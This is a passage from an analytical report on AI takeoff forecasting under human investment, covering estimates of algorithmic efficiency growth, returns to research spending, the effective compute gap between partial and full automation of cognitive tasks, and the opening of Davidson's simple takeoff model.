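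Patel and Han are cautious about what this implies for frontier models, because their runs were tiny by current standards, covered only pretraining and gave noisy benchmark scores. They suspect that careful data selection helps large models less, because large models have room to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers have to repeat it. Compute savings also undercount the value of research on models, much of which made larger runs possible by keeping training stable or fitting the model into memory.

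Replications of GPT-2 support the same conclusion. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), estimates that modern data cut the text needed to match the smallest GPT-2 by a factor of about 10, but cut the text needed to match the largest by a factor of only 3 to 4. Part of even that saving came from less repetition, because OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, whereas the replications used mostly fresh text. Gundlach guesses that data quality alone accounts for a factor of 2 to 4, well below Patel and Han's 12.

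In the baseline, data improvements count as human investment as long as people collect and filter the data. These improvements may be harder to sustain than algorithmic ones, because developers can filter a fixed supply of text only so far. Synthetic data might ease that limit, but Patel and Han did not test it.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides a detailed record of algorithmic progress made mostly by people. Contestants race to train a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. Only four records credit an AI agent, each time alongside a person, though other contestants may have used AI tools without crediting them.

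Gundlach treats the contest's 31-fold gain as progress made from 2019 to 2026, which works out to a factor of 1.6 a year at fixed data and model size. The contest took 22 months to reach that gain, a factor of 6.5 a year, but it started from a reproduction of GPT-2, a 2019 design, and the early records mostly used techniques that researchers had already published. Nearly all of the gain came from using fewer operations and very little from running them faster. Including better data raises Gundlach's rate to a factor of about 2.2 a year.

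The speedrun's rate of 1.6 times a year matches the rate Gundlach interpolates from the LSTM and Transformer experiments for models of about 10^18 FLOP, but the two sources disagree about the years they both cover. For 2019 to 2023, the experiments predict a total gain of 2.9 times, while the speedrun implies 6.8. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher rate for GPT-2-level training, 2.5 times a year, based on a 700-fold fall in training time from 2019 to 2026. Whichever figure is right, a contest at one fixed size cannot reveal gains that grow with scale, and it rewards tricks that work only at that size.

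### Measuring one gain at two scales

The amount by which scale dependence inflates a measured rate depends on how much compute grew between the two algorithms being compared. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP, and its best model of 2026 with new algorithms and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the efficiency gain is about 3.3 times (10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25).

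To remove the effect of scale, the company could train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only the 2025 amount of compute. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain is a factor of 2.5. On a log scale, about a quarter of the measured progress then came from tripling the compute.

Davidson guesses that AI companies measure progress roughly in the first way every few months, and concludes that the inflation in their figures is small. Frequent comparisons limit the inflation because last year's algorithms and this year's both use Transformers, so the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM cancels out. The inflation can be much larger over long periods. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP but by a factor of 4 at 10^25. This problem can affect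 estimates that span 2012 to 2023 and any forecast that measures effective compute against the algorithms of a fixed year such as 2020.

The main estimates measure different things, which explains some of the disagreement between them:

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) | 0.43 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmark scores of frontier models | 6× (1–50×) | 0.78 |
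| Epoch AI | Best guess for all of training | 10× (2–50×) | 1.0 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | Cheapest models at each capability level, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 1.2–1.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extrapolated to 2023 compute | 2.1× (1.8–2.6×) | 0.32 |
| Patel and Han | Data and models at 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.9× | 0.27 |
| Gundlach | GPT-2-sized models with fixed data, 2019–2026 | 1.6× | 0.21 |

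The low estimates mostly come from small models or leave out improvements in data and post-training, and the highest estimate describes developers behind the frontier. For frontier developers whose compute keeps growing at its past rate, 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year seems a reasonable range.

### If compute slows, so do algorithms

Davidson's equation adds the growth of algorithmic efficiency to the growth of training compute as though each could change without the other. If some algorithmic gains depend on scale, a better version is:

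growth of effective compute = (1 + s) × growth of training compute + a

Here a is how fast efficiency would grow if training compute stayed constant, and s is how many OOMs of efficiency come with each additional OOM of training compute. The usual calculation sets s to zero.

If training compute grows 0.7 OOM a year and measured efficiency grows 0.4, effective compute grows 1.1 OOM a year for as long as both trends continue, whatever the value of s. Now suppose that half of the efficiency growth depends on scale, so that a is 0.2 and s is about 0.29. If lower spending then halves the growth of training compute to 0.35 OOM a year, the usual calculation predicts that effective compute will grow 0.75 OOM a year, but with scale dependence it grows 0.65. If training compute stopped growing, the two predictions would be 0.4 and 0.2. The share of one half is an assumption. Davidson's made-up example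 implies a quarter, and comparing the 63% annual growth in the Transformer example with Gundlach and colleagues' 2.1-fold total implies about two thirds.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme model in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute. In this model, if compute stops growing, capability eventually does too. They also give a reason to doubt that the real world works this way. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute stalled, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that get the most out of a fixed budget, as many academic groups already do.

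Recent history also suggests that algorithmic progress doesn't depend entirely on scale, since the best models after GPT-4 improved greatly with only modest growth in training compute. Epoch AI thinks better data explains recent gains of this kind more easily than scale does. But setting *s* to zero would be just as wrong, and *a* might not stay constant. Some improvements barely show up in small experiments, so researchers with less compute would find fewer of them, and a company that cut its spending on training would probably cut its research budget too.

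## How does research spending turn into better chips and algorithms?

Davidson forecasts price-performance and algorithmic efficiency from the amount of research people pay for. Extrapolating past growth would be simpler, but it would give the same forecast whether research budgets doubled or stayed flat. Davidson's forecast depends heavily on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times price-performance or algorithmic efficiency doubles each time the cumulative research on it doubles.

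### Ideas get harder to find

The underlying law comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of the technology (such as operations per dollar), I is the research input per year, and θ is a constant. If β is positive, growth slows as the technology improves, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. The exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. It is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work.

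With λ equal to 1, the law says that A^β rises by a fixed amount for each unit of research. Leaving aside the starting level, A^β is then proportional to R, the cumulative research input, which gives:

A = constant × R^r, where r = 1/β

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time turns this into a rule about growth:

growth rate of A = r × growth rate of R

For other values of λ, r is λ/β. If r is 1.25, doubling cumulative research makes the technology 2^1.25, or about 2.4, times better. Each doubling of the technology takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. That is 1.7 times as much when r is 1.25 and 1.14 times as much when r is 5.2.

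Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Research inside the model drives progress, but steady progress needs ever more research. How fast research grows depends on things outside the model, such as population or investors' enthusiasm.

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. According to the summary in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed substantially more research labour to keep improving at the same rate. Spending on semiconductor research, for instance, has grown for decades, but chip price-performance now improves more slowly than in the 1970s.

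Erdil and colleagues doubt that the data are good enough to establish the law. They reanalysed Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole US economy from 1948 to 2014, when research input grew 5.15% a year and productivity 1.41%. Dividing productivity growth by input growth gives an r of about 0.27, close to the original estimate of 0.32. But the two series rise together so smoothly that the 66 annual observations provide only about as much information as three would for estimating β and λ separately. They could not even rule out, at the usual level of statistical significance, that research input had no effect on productivity. They extend this criticism to the other industries in Bloom and colleagues' study, and note that earlier critics thought the study's choice of research input especially questionable for chips.

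Because r is a ratio of two trends, its value depends on whether the analyst has chosen the right ones. This is a more reasonable conclusion than saying that chip research does not improve chips.

### Davidson's estimate for chips

For the full *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), Davidson took Bloom and colleagues' series for semiconductor research spending, extended it beyond 2015 and adjusted it for inflation. Dividing the growth of operations per dollar by the growth of cumulative spending gives r:

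| Period | Growth of operations per dollar | Growth of cumulative research | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 53% | 7.9% | 6.7 |
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, graphics processors only | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

Growth rates here are instantaneous. Davidson uses 5.2 as the current value of r. Chip research has therefore been far more productive than research in the economy as a whole, even though it too has become harder. Slower growth in spending explains only part of the slowdown after 2008. If r had stayed at 7.1, operations per dollar would have grown by about 38% a year instead of 23%.

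The estimate is rough because the first three rows depend on price-performance data from only 1970, 2008 and 2018, and because it is unclear which research to count. Davidson counts the whole semiconductor industry, which spent about $70–80 billion a year on research, but work on AI chips alone cost perhaps a few billion. A smaller field usually grows faster, which lowers r. Nvidia's research budget grew 14% a year from 2005 to 2021, and if that were the right input, 28% growth in price-performance would imply an r of only 2. Either measure could still lead to a similar forecast, as long as the projected spending covered the same research as the estimate of r.

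The past may also be too generous a guide. Davidson's full simulation gradually lowers r as chips approach physical limits.

### Davidson's estimate for algorithms

The data on algorithms are much worse. Davidson measured research input with counts of the people publishing papers in three areas of machine learning, adjusted for salaries in their countries. Between 2012 and 2020 this measure grew 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in research on graphs (networks of linked data). He measured progress with an OpenAI study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012, halved every 16 months, an efficiency growth rate of 52% a year.

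Dividing 52% by the 20% for computer vision gives an r of about 2.5. Davidson then halved it to 1.25 because researchers can test ideas on image recognition quickly and cheaply, and because an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra had assumed that algorithms for training human-level AI would improve about half as fast. The halving is a judgement without separate data to support it. Davidson's simulations allow r to range from 0.8 to 5, and he calls the report's investment figures "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

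Davidson expected cumulative spending on algorithm research to grow about 25% a year once investors recognised AI's potential. Multiplying that rate by 1.25 gives efficiency growth of 31% a year, a doubling every 2.2 years. That is 0.13 orders of magnitude a year, well below the 0.4 to 0.8 that seems reasonable for recent frontier developers.

### Why a larger budget takes years to show

Progress depends on the growth of cumulative research, which responds slowly to a change in annual spending:

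growth rate of cumulative research = this year's research / all research so far

If spending has long grown 5% a year, all past research adds up to 20 years of spending at the current level, so a year's spending adds 5% to the total. Suppose annual spending on chip research then starts to grow 17% a year, which is Davidson's guess for after the world recognizes AI's importance. In the first year, the extra money is tiny compared with the accumulated total. In Davidson's calculation, cumulative research is growing only about 7.7% a year after four years, and its growth rate passes 10% after about eight. Price-performance grows r times as fast as cumulative research, so with r at 5.2 it would grow 26% a year at the start, about 55% after eight years and eventually 88%.

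A sudden jump in spending would work much faster. If the industry doubled its research budget overnight, cumulative research would immediately grow at 10% a year instead of 5%. Davidson thinks such a jump is plausible but doubts the field could use so much new money productively.

The same arithmetic applies when spending stops growing. Suppose past research on algorithms equals four years of current spending. Cumulative research is growing 25% a year, so with r at 1.25 algorithms improve at about 31% a year. Now hold annual spending flat:

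| Years of flat spending | Cumulative research, in years of current spending | Its growth rate | Growth of algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 25% | 31% |
| 4 | 8 | 12.5% | 16% |
| 12 | 16 | 6.3% | 8% |

If research spending stops growing, the rate of progress halves within four years, even without cuts to budgets or staff. Over those four years, algorithms become 2.4 times as efficient, compared with 3.5 times if spending keeps growing. After twelve years, the figures are 5.7 and 43 times.

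The faster research was growing before spending went flat, the sooner progress slows. The rate of progress halves in four years if the earlier growth was 25%, but takes twenty years to halve if it was 5%. Chip research has grown more slowly than algorithmic research, so chip progress would slow much more gradually if both budgets stopped growing.

### Later estimates of r

Later researchers have mostly found values of r between about 0.8 and 2 for software. Erdil and colleagues estimated an r of about 0.8 for Stockfish, an open-source chess program, treating a gain of about 100 points in playing strength as a doubling of efficiency. Their survey also covered several other kinds of software, and *GATE* adopts 1.25 as a typical value from it. That value matches Davidson's partly by coincidence, because Davidson's came from an arbitrary halving.

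Chan and colleagues report an analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The 90% intervals are wide, and the widest runs from 0.4 to 2.7. Like Davidson, Ho and Whitfill measured research input by counting authors of published papers, which is an increasingly poor measure of a field whose leading companies publish little.

Cunningham and colleagues looked at frontier companies instead. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency was tripling each year, and estimated that the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments were both roughly tripling too. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs gives ln 3 / ln 3, so r is 1. This calculation assumes steady progress, because only then do annual and cumulative research grow at the same rate. The result also depends on the estimate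 of algorithmic progress. Replacing the tripling with growth of 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year gives an r between 0.8 and 1.7.

These estimates suggest that Davidson's r for algorithms was about right but that the forecast of investment was much too low. Research input at the leading companies has grown far faster than 25% a year, and so has efficiency. Part of the difference comes from counting a few fast-growing companies instead of the whole field. Rapid growth also means that progress would slow sooner if input stopped growing. If research input triples every year, all past research amounts to about eleven months of work at the current level, so holding input flat would halve the rate of progress in that time.

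Much of the interest in r comes from the debate about automated research. If AI systems did all the research with a fixed stock of chips, progress would speed up by itself if r were above 1 and fade if it were below. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls Erdil and colleagues' work the most detailed study of the question and judges the evidence inconclusive. In the human-investment baseline, better algorithms do not add to the number of researchers, so 1 is not a threshold, and an r of 0.9 gives only slightly slower progress than an r of 1.1.

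Several known biases also matter less in the baseline. Scale-dependent algorithms inflate past estimates of r because training compute was growing quickly at the time, and Davidson argues that forecasts of automated research should use a slightly lower value. A human-only forecast needs this correction only if growth in training compute slows. However, Chan and colleagues point out that most estimates leave out post-training and would be higher if they included it.

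### Do researchers or computers limit progress?

So far "research input" has been a single quantity, but AI research uses both people and computing power. Most of that computing power goes to experiments: Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A common way to combine the two inputs is:

research input = researchers^(1−a) × compute^a

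If companies spend their money efficiently, *a* equals compute's share of the research budget. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) puts the share of capital, meaning equipment of all kinds, at about 0.20 in research organisations generally. At AI companies, however, Cottier and colleagues found that only about a third of the cost of developing frontier models went to researchers, which would make *a* about two thirds. Doubling the number of researchers would then raise research input by 26%, and doubling compute would raise it by 59%. With *a* at 0.20, the figures would be 74% and 15%. But budgets reflect only what companies believe each input is worth, and companies growing this fast may be buying whatever they can get.

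The formula also assumes that more of one input can always make up for less of the other, at a steadily worsening rate. The main dispute is whether this is too pessimistic or too optimistic. Researchers with little compute could design their experiments more carefully and run only the most promising ones, or they could run out of ways to find out which ideas work.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly buyers shift from one input to another when relative prices change. Above 1, the inputs are good substitutes. Near 0, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it in 2025 from the staff, wages and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two opposite answers:

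- If raw computing power is what matters, the elasticity is about 2.6. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies responded by buying far more of it per employee.
- If researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, the elasticity is about zero. Such experiments became more expensive as the runs grew, yet companies devoted more of their budgets to them, as they would if they had no substitute.

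Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive, and the second estimate is especially shaky. Few companies disclose their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always the same multiple of training compute, which makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant. If the elasticity were also near zero, research input would hardly have grown in a decade and algorithmic progress should have slowed noticeably, but it does not seem to have slowed. An elasticity near zero is therefore hard to believe unless researchers also became much better at learning from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs, but may learn little from them about what works at the frontier.

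Compute is a more obvious bottleneck for automated research, where the supply of AI researchers could explode while the number of chips barely changes. When only people do research, the shortage is more likely to be of people. Companies can buy chips faster than universities can train scientists. Suppose compute for experiments triples every year while the number of researchers grows 20%, and r is 1. With a at two thirds, algorithmic efficiency would grow about 2.2 times a year. If researchers and compute were useful only in fixed proportions, efficiency growth would eventually fall to about 1.2 times a year, however many chips the companies bought. (Tadepalli uses a formula that combines labour and compute to explain Anthropic's recent acceleration.)

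The dispute also affects what happens if spending stalls. A fixed research budget in dollars still buys more computing power each year because chips keep improving. If compute can substitute for researchers, research input would keep growing, and algorithmic progress would slow less than in the flat-spending example, where every input stays constant. If progress depends on frontier-sized experiments, the size of the largest training runs also matters. When those runs grow faster than the compute set aside for research, each company can run fewer full-sized tests. If training runs stopped growing, companies could run more of these tests, and the better experiments would make up for some of the progress lost through smaller training runs.

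## How much more effective compute separates partial from full automation?

The length of takeoff depends as much on the effective FLOP gap as on how fast compute and algorithms grow. Davidson's best guess for the gap is four orders of magnitude (OOMs), but he considers anything from one OOM to eight plausible. At a constant growth rate, takeoff lasts eight times as long with an eight-OOM gap as with a one-OOM gap.

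Davidson borrows an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pictured human abilities as a landscape that AI is slowly flooding. In Davidson's version, the area of each piece of land is the pay people earn for a task, and its height is the effective compute AI needs to do it. The gap is how far the water has to rise between covering a fifth of the land and covering the last peak. Nobody has surveyed this landscape, so the *Takeoff speeds report* relies on indirect evidence and weights each kind from 1 to 5:

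| Evidence | Suggested gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute needed for full automation | Sets an upper limit | 5 |
| Weakness of AI in 2022 | With the row above, below about 9 OOMs | 3 |
| Differences between kinds of task | About 5 OOMs, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Improvement within one kind of task | About 5 OOMs | 3 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2–3 OOMs, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
| Animal brain size and ability | About 3 OOMs, possibly 1 | 2 |
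| Difficulty of partly automating jobs | Smaller | 4 |
| Training on long tasks | Above 5 OOMs | 2 |

### Davidson's evidence

The upper limit comes from Davidson's median guess that full automation would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The largest training run in 2022 had used about 3 × 10^24, so the gap could not be much more than 11 OOMs. Davidson also judged that even 300 times more compute, about 10^27 FLOP, would not get AI to 20% of tasks, which lowers the limit to nine. The 10^36 figure is the weak point, because it rests largely on comparisons between AI systems and biological brains. Davidson's best guess for the gap would be two to three OOMs if full automation took only 10^30 FLOP, and five to six if it took 10^38 or more.

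The estimate of five OOMs for improvement within one kind of task comes from language models. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2, or 2.5 OOMs. After trying both, Davidson guessed that once AI could do 20% of language tasks, two more increases of that size would let it do the rest. Go suggests a smaller gap. Each doubling of training compute raised AlphaGo's rating by 300 to 700 points, and about 2,800 points separate an intermediate amateur from the world's best player. Crossing that range would take four to nine doublings, or one to three OOMs.

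*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a critique that Davidson commissioned, objects that progress within a single field is the wrong kind of evidence. AI overtook the best Go players while it was still useless for most jobs, so the range of human skill at Go is a poor guide to how far apart the easiest and hardest jobs are. The reviewer would rely more on differences between fields. In one extrapolation of GPT models' scores, models pass 90% on the first benchmark four to five OOMs of training compute before they do so on the last. Davidson reduced this to three, mainly because newer models use compute more efficiently, then added two because paid work is more varied than benchmarks. Some training methods also need much more compute than others. AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft II partly by trial and error, was about the size of GPT-1 but took some four OOMs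 more compute to train. If some jobs need that kind of training, the gap could be as wide as eight OOMs.

Evidence from brains suggests a narrower gap. Davidson found that a 10% larger human brain is associated with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase in size is 24 such steps, which would add about 110 points. He thought this was enough to get from less than 20% of economic tasks to nearly all of them. A model ten times larger needs ten times the data, and so about 100 times the training compute, which would make the gap two OOMs. This extrapolates a correlation among ordinary people far beyond the range observed. The reviewer also knows of no evidence that people with larger brains learn from more data, and without the extra data the gap would be only one OOM. Comparing humans with chimpanzees gives a gap of one to two OOMs, and comparing humans with rats gives four to six.

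A bigger problem with brain comparisons is that AI's abilities are uneven. A calculator multiplies seven-digit numbers instantly but can do almost nothing else. Machines can therefore take over many tasks long before they have the general ability of a person who could do them, so the gap in effective compute between partial and full automation is probably wider than brain sizes suggest.

The difficulty of partly automating jobs is a reason to expect a smaller gap, though it is unclear how much smaller. An AI that writes presentations only from specially formatted plans saves little time if someone has to prepare the plans. Davidson imagines an economy with 100 basic tasks in which every job requires 90 of them, and firms cannot use AI in a job until it can do 80 of the 90. AI would make almost no difference until it could do most of the tasks, and then it would take over all the jobs at about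 the same time. The reviewer would prefer to model delays in reorganising work separately, because they can change the course of takeoff in ways that a smaller gap does not.

Finally, some tasks may require much more compute to learn because their results take so long to appear. A model that has to wait a month to see whether an action worked gets feedback about five OOMs more slowly than one that can tell within ten seconds. If short tasks were enough for 20% automation but full automation required training on month-long ones, the gap would be above five OOMs. Davidson gave this argument little weight because he was unsure that training compute scales with task length in this way.

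Davidson settled on four orders of magnitude (OOMs) as a compromise. The reviewer objects that several of the figures behind it are lower limits, which it makes no sense to average. If one argument shows that the gap is at least two OOMs and another shows that it is at least five, then the gap is at least five. This criticism is persuasive, and the main remaining reason to stay as low as four is the difficulty of partial automation.

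### Capabilities sped up while training compute stayed on trend

None of this evidence comes from models after 2022. The best record of progress since then is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI scales so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On this scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) scored 126 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scored 162.

Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting models that came before reasoning models and another to the record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score rose 6 points a year on the first line and has risen 14 points a year on the second, which starts with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024. The second line also started almost five points above the first, a one-off jump equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier rate.

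The speed-up is clearer than its exact size or date. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a 90% speed-up starting in April 2024, before the first reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best, but several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well. There was no acceleration on the fourth measure, from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get five attempts and no outside tools.

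Training compute, however, kept growing at Epoch AI's trend of 0.7 OOM a year, so each OOM came with about 9 ECI points before reasoning models and about 20 after. Individual models show the same change. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 with less training compute, and Grok 4 scored 8 points higher than Grok 3 with about 1.4 times as much.

This can fit into Davidson's framework in two ways. Suppose that before reasoning models, effective compute grew 1.2 OOMs a year, with 0.7 from training compute and 0.5 from algorithms. Each OOM of effective compute then raised ECI by 5 points.

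- If an OOM still buys 5 points, effective compute now grows 2.8 OOMs a year. Algorithms contribute 2.1 of that, which means they become about 125 times as efficient every year.
- If effective compute still grows 1.2 OOMs a year, each OOM now buys about 12 points.

Takeoff is faster in the first case because effective compute grows faster, and in the second because the gap is narrower. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has to gain 20 points to get from 20% of tasks to all of them. The gap would be 4 OOMs in the first case and 1.7 in the second, but developers would take the same number of years to cross it in either case. A forecaster who both raised the growth rate and narrowed the gap would count the same acceleration twice.

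The data do not show which description is better. Ho, Denain and colleagues assume that a given increase in compute always produces the same gain in capability, but they note that new algorithms could change this and that they have too little data to test it. The ECI also does not directly measure the size of the gap, because it does not weight tasks by their economic value.

### Reasoning models do not fit the measure well

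Effective compute works best as a measure when a new method does what more pretraining would have done, but with less compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times more pretraining compute to match o1 on three tests of science and mathematics. That is a gain of one OOM, which at 5 ECI points per OOM is close to the jump in the ECI when reasoning models appeared, although the match may be partly luck. That gain does not explain why progress stayed faster afterwards.

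On some tasks, it may not make sense to convert chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, into an equivalent amount of compute. The reviewer had warned that measures of algorithmic efficiency would miss this qualitative advance. If no realistic amount of pretraining would let a model solve a problem without writing out the steps, chain of thought has no meaningful compute equivalent for that problem.

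Longer thinking causes another difficulty, because a model's capability then depends on how much compute it uses to answer as well as how much went into training. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson thought that using more compute to answer could cut the training compute needed for full automation by one to three OOMs or more, but left this out of the main estimate. The reviewer wanted it included, with a limit of about three OOMs. Longer thinking also uses more chips per task, so AI could be able to perform a task years before there were enough chips to replace everyone who does it, which would delay Davidson's milestones.

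Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, may also have made AI's abilities more uneven. It is easiest to use when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's three accelerating measures mostly cover those two fields, and Epoch AI warns that AI progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work. In that case AI would reach 20% of tasks sooner, but the hardest tasks would be as far away as before, and the gap would be wider than it looked in 2023.

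AI has improved quickly at research mathematics, a favourable field. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, while GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Fable 5 scored higher. Fable 5 came out less than seven months after Opus 4.5. On its usual trend, training compute would have grown by only 0.4 OOM in that time, though Anthropic may have increased its own by more. This supports the reviewer's view that the range of difficulty within a field is weak evidence about the size of the whole gap between partial and full automation.

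### Has AI passed the 20% milestone?

In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP of effective compute. A reasonable guess for a leading model's training run in 2026 is 10^27 FLOP. If algorithms have improved by 0.4 to 0.8 OOM a year since 2020, that run is equivalent to between 10^29.4 and 10^31.8 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The 20% milestone would then be 0.2 to 2.6 OOMs away, and if the run were four times larger, it could already have passed the milestone. This is weak evidence of how close the milestone is, because Davidson got 10^32 by guessing the compute needed for full automation and subtracting a guess at the gap between 20% and full automation.

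Researchers could test the milestone directly by drawing a random sample of work tasks, weighted by pay, and having firms try to hand each one over to AI profitably within a year. Without such a test, forecasters have to rely on indirect measures, which give conflicting results.

Benchmarks make AI look closest to the milestone. They mostly consist of self-contained problems with clear answers, and developers train their models on similar ones. A high score on FrontierMath shows remarkable mathematical ability, but research mathematicians earn a tiny fraction of the world's wages. Most paid work also depends on knowing things about a particular firm or customer, and no benchmark supplies that information.

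The length of tasks AI can complete is a better guide to whether it can work unsupervised. METR's time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI found that this horizon also began to grow faster with reasoning models. But a model that fails half the time would need constant checking, and the tasks are mainly in software, so a model with a long horizon in programming could still have a short one in management or nursing.

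AI looks furthest from 20% automation when measured by revenue. Davidson's figure of $10 trillion a year for 20% automation is about $500 billion for each 1% of cognitive tasks, so even several hundred billion dollars a year in AI revenue would correspond to only about 1% of tasks. This underestimates what AI *could* do, because customers keep part of the value and many firms have not yet reorganised their work. For AI to have reached 20% with revenue of $500 billion, its potential value would have to be about twenty times that revenue. Slow adoption and low prices could explain a ratio that large, but that is a strong assumption.

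AI has probably passed 20% automation in programming and some other computer work. It is uncertain whether AI has passed 20% across all cognitive work, and the evidence fits a date slightly before late 2026 about as well as one slightly after.

### How much of the gap may remain

If AI passed the milestone only recently, nearly the whole gap remains. If it did so in late 2025, the remaining gap depends on how the ECI is interpreted. At 1.2 OOMs a year, 2.8 of Davidson's four OOMs would remain in late 2026, and at 2.8 OOMs a year, 1.2 would remain. At either rate, developers would have crossed more than one OOM while AI still cannot do every cognitive task, which would rule out a gap of one OOM.

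If AI reaches the 20% milestone early, a forecaster has to revise the total effective compute needed for full automation, the gap between the milestone and that total, or both. Suppose AI reached 20% at 10^30 FLOP of effective compute instead of 10^32. If full automation still takes 10^36 FLOP, the gap grows from four OOMs to six. If the gap is still four OOMs, full automation takes only 10^34 FLOP.

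The tasks that remain after partial automation may be the ones that current training methods suit least. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI can get better at a task through repeated attempts. The first results suggest that AI struggles to learn from experience, which people do throughout their working lives. Work whose quality is hard to check may also remain, because developers have no easy way to reward a model for doing it well.

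Davidson's simulation interpolates between 20% and 100% automation, and places AI that can do half of all tasks a little under halfway across the gap. If the gap is four OOMs, such an AI would still be about 2.3 OOMs short of full automation. The remaining gap could be much smaller if many of the remaining tasks depend on one missing skill, such as learning on the job, and developers find a way to teach it, or much larger if each task needs its own training data, in which case more compute would do little to close it.

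## How long does takeoff last when only human investment drives it?

If the effective FLOP gap is four orders of magnitude (OOMs), human investment alone would take AI from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in about eight years, according to Davidson's simple model. A more detailed simulation gives about twelve years. Both figures date from 2023, and effective compute has since grown much faster than either calculation assumed. At recent growth rates, developers would cross the same gap in about three and a half years.

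### Davidson's simple model

The simple model starts at "wake-up", the point at which investors and governments recognise what AI could be worth. From then on, Davidson assumes these growth rates:

| Quantity | Growth after wake-up | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|
| World spending on AI chips | Doubles every 3 years | 0.10 |
| Price-performance | Doubles about every 3 years at first, then faster | 0.10, rising |
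| Algorithmic efficiency | Doubles every 2.2 years | 0.14 |
| Share of the world's chips in the largest run | 72% a year, up to a limit | 0.31, then 0 |

The first and last rows together determine spending on the largest training run. Davidson bases his guess for chip spending on past growth in semiconductor revenue, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and how quickly countries expanded munitions production in wartime. The rates for price-performance and algorithms come from the law of research returns and a forecast of research budgets.

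The share of chips used in the largest training run can't grow for long. In 2023 Davidson estimated that developers could raise it by three to four orders of magnitude, but he expected room for only one to two by 2030, because training runs would have grown in the meantime. The takeoff calculation assumes room for one order of magnitude.

This gives takeoff two phases. Effective compute grows by about 0.7 OOM a year while the share is rising, and by about 0.4 once the share has reached its limit. (The first three rows of the table add up to only 0.34. The difference is probably due to price-performance, which speeds up as larger research budgets take effect.) For a gap of four OOMs, the calculation goes like this:

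1. At 72% a year, the share takes 3.2 years to grow tenfold. Effective compute grows by 2.3 OOMs in that time.
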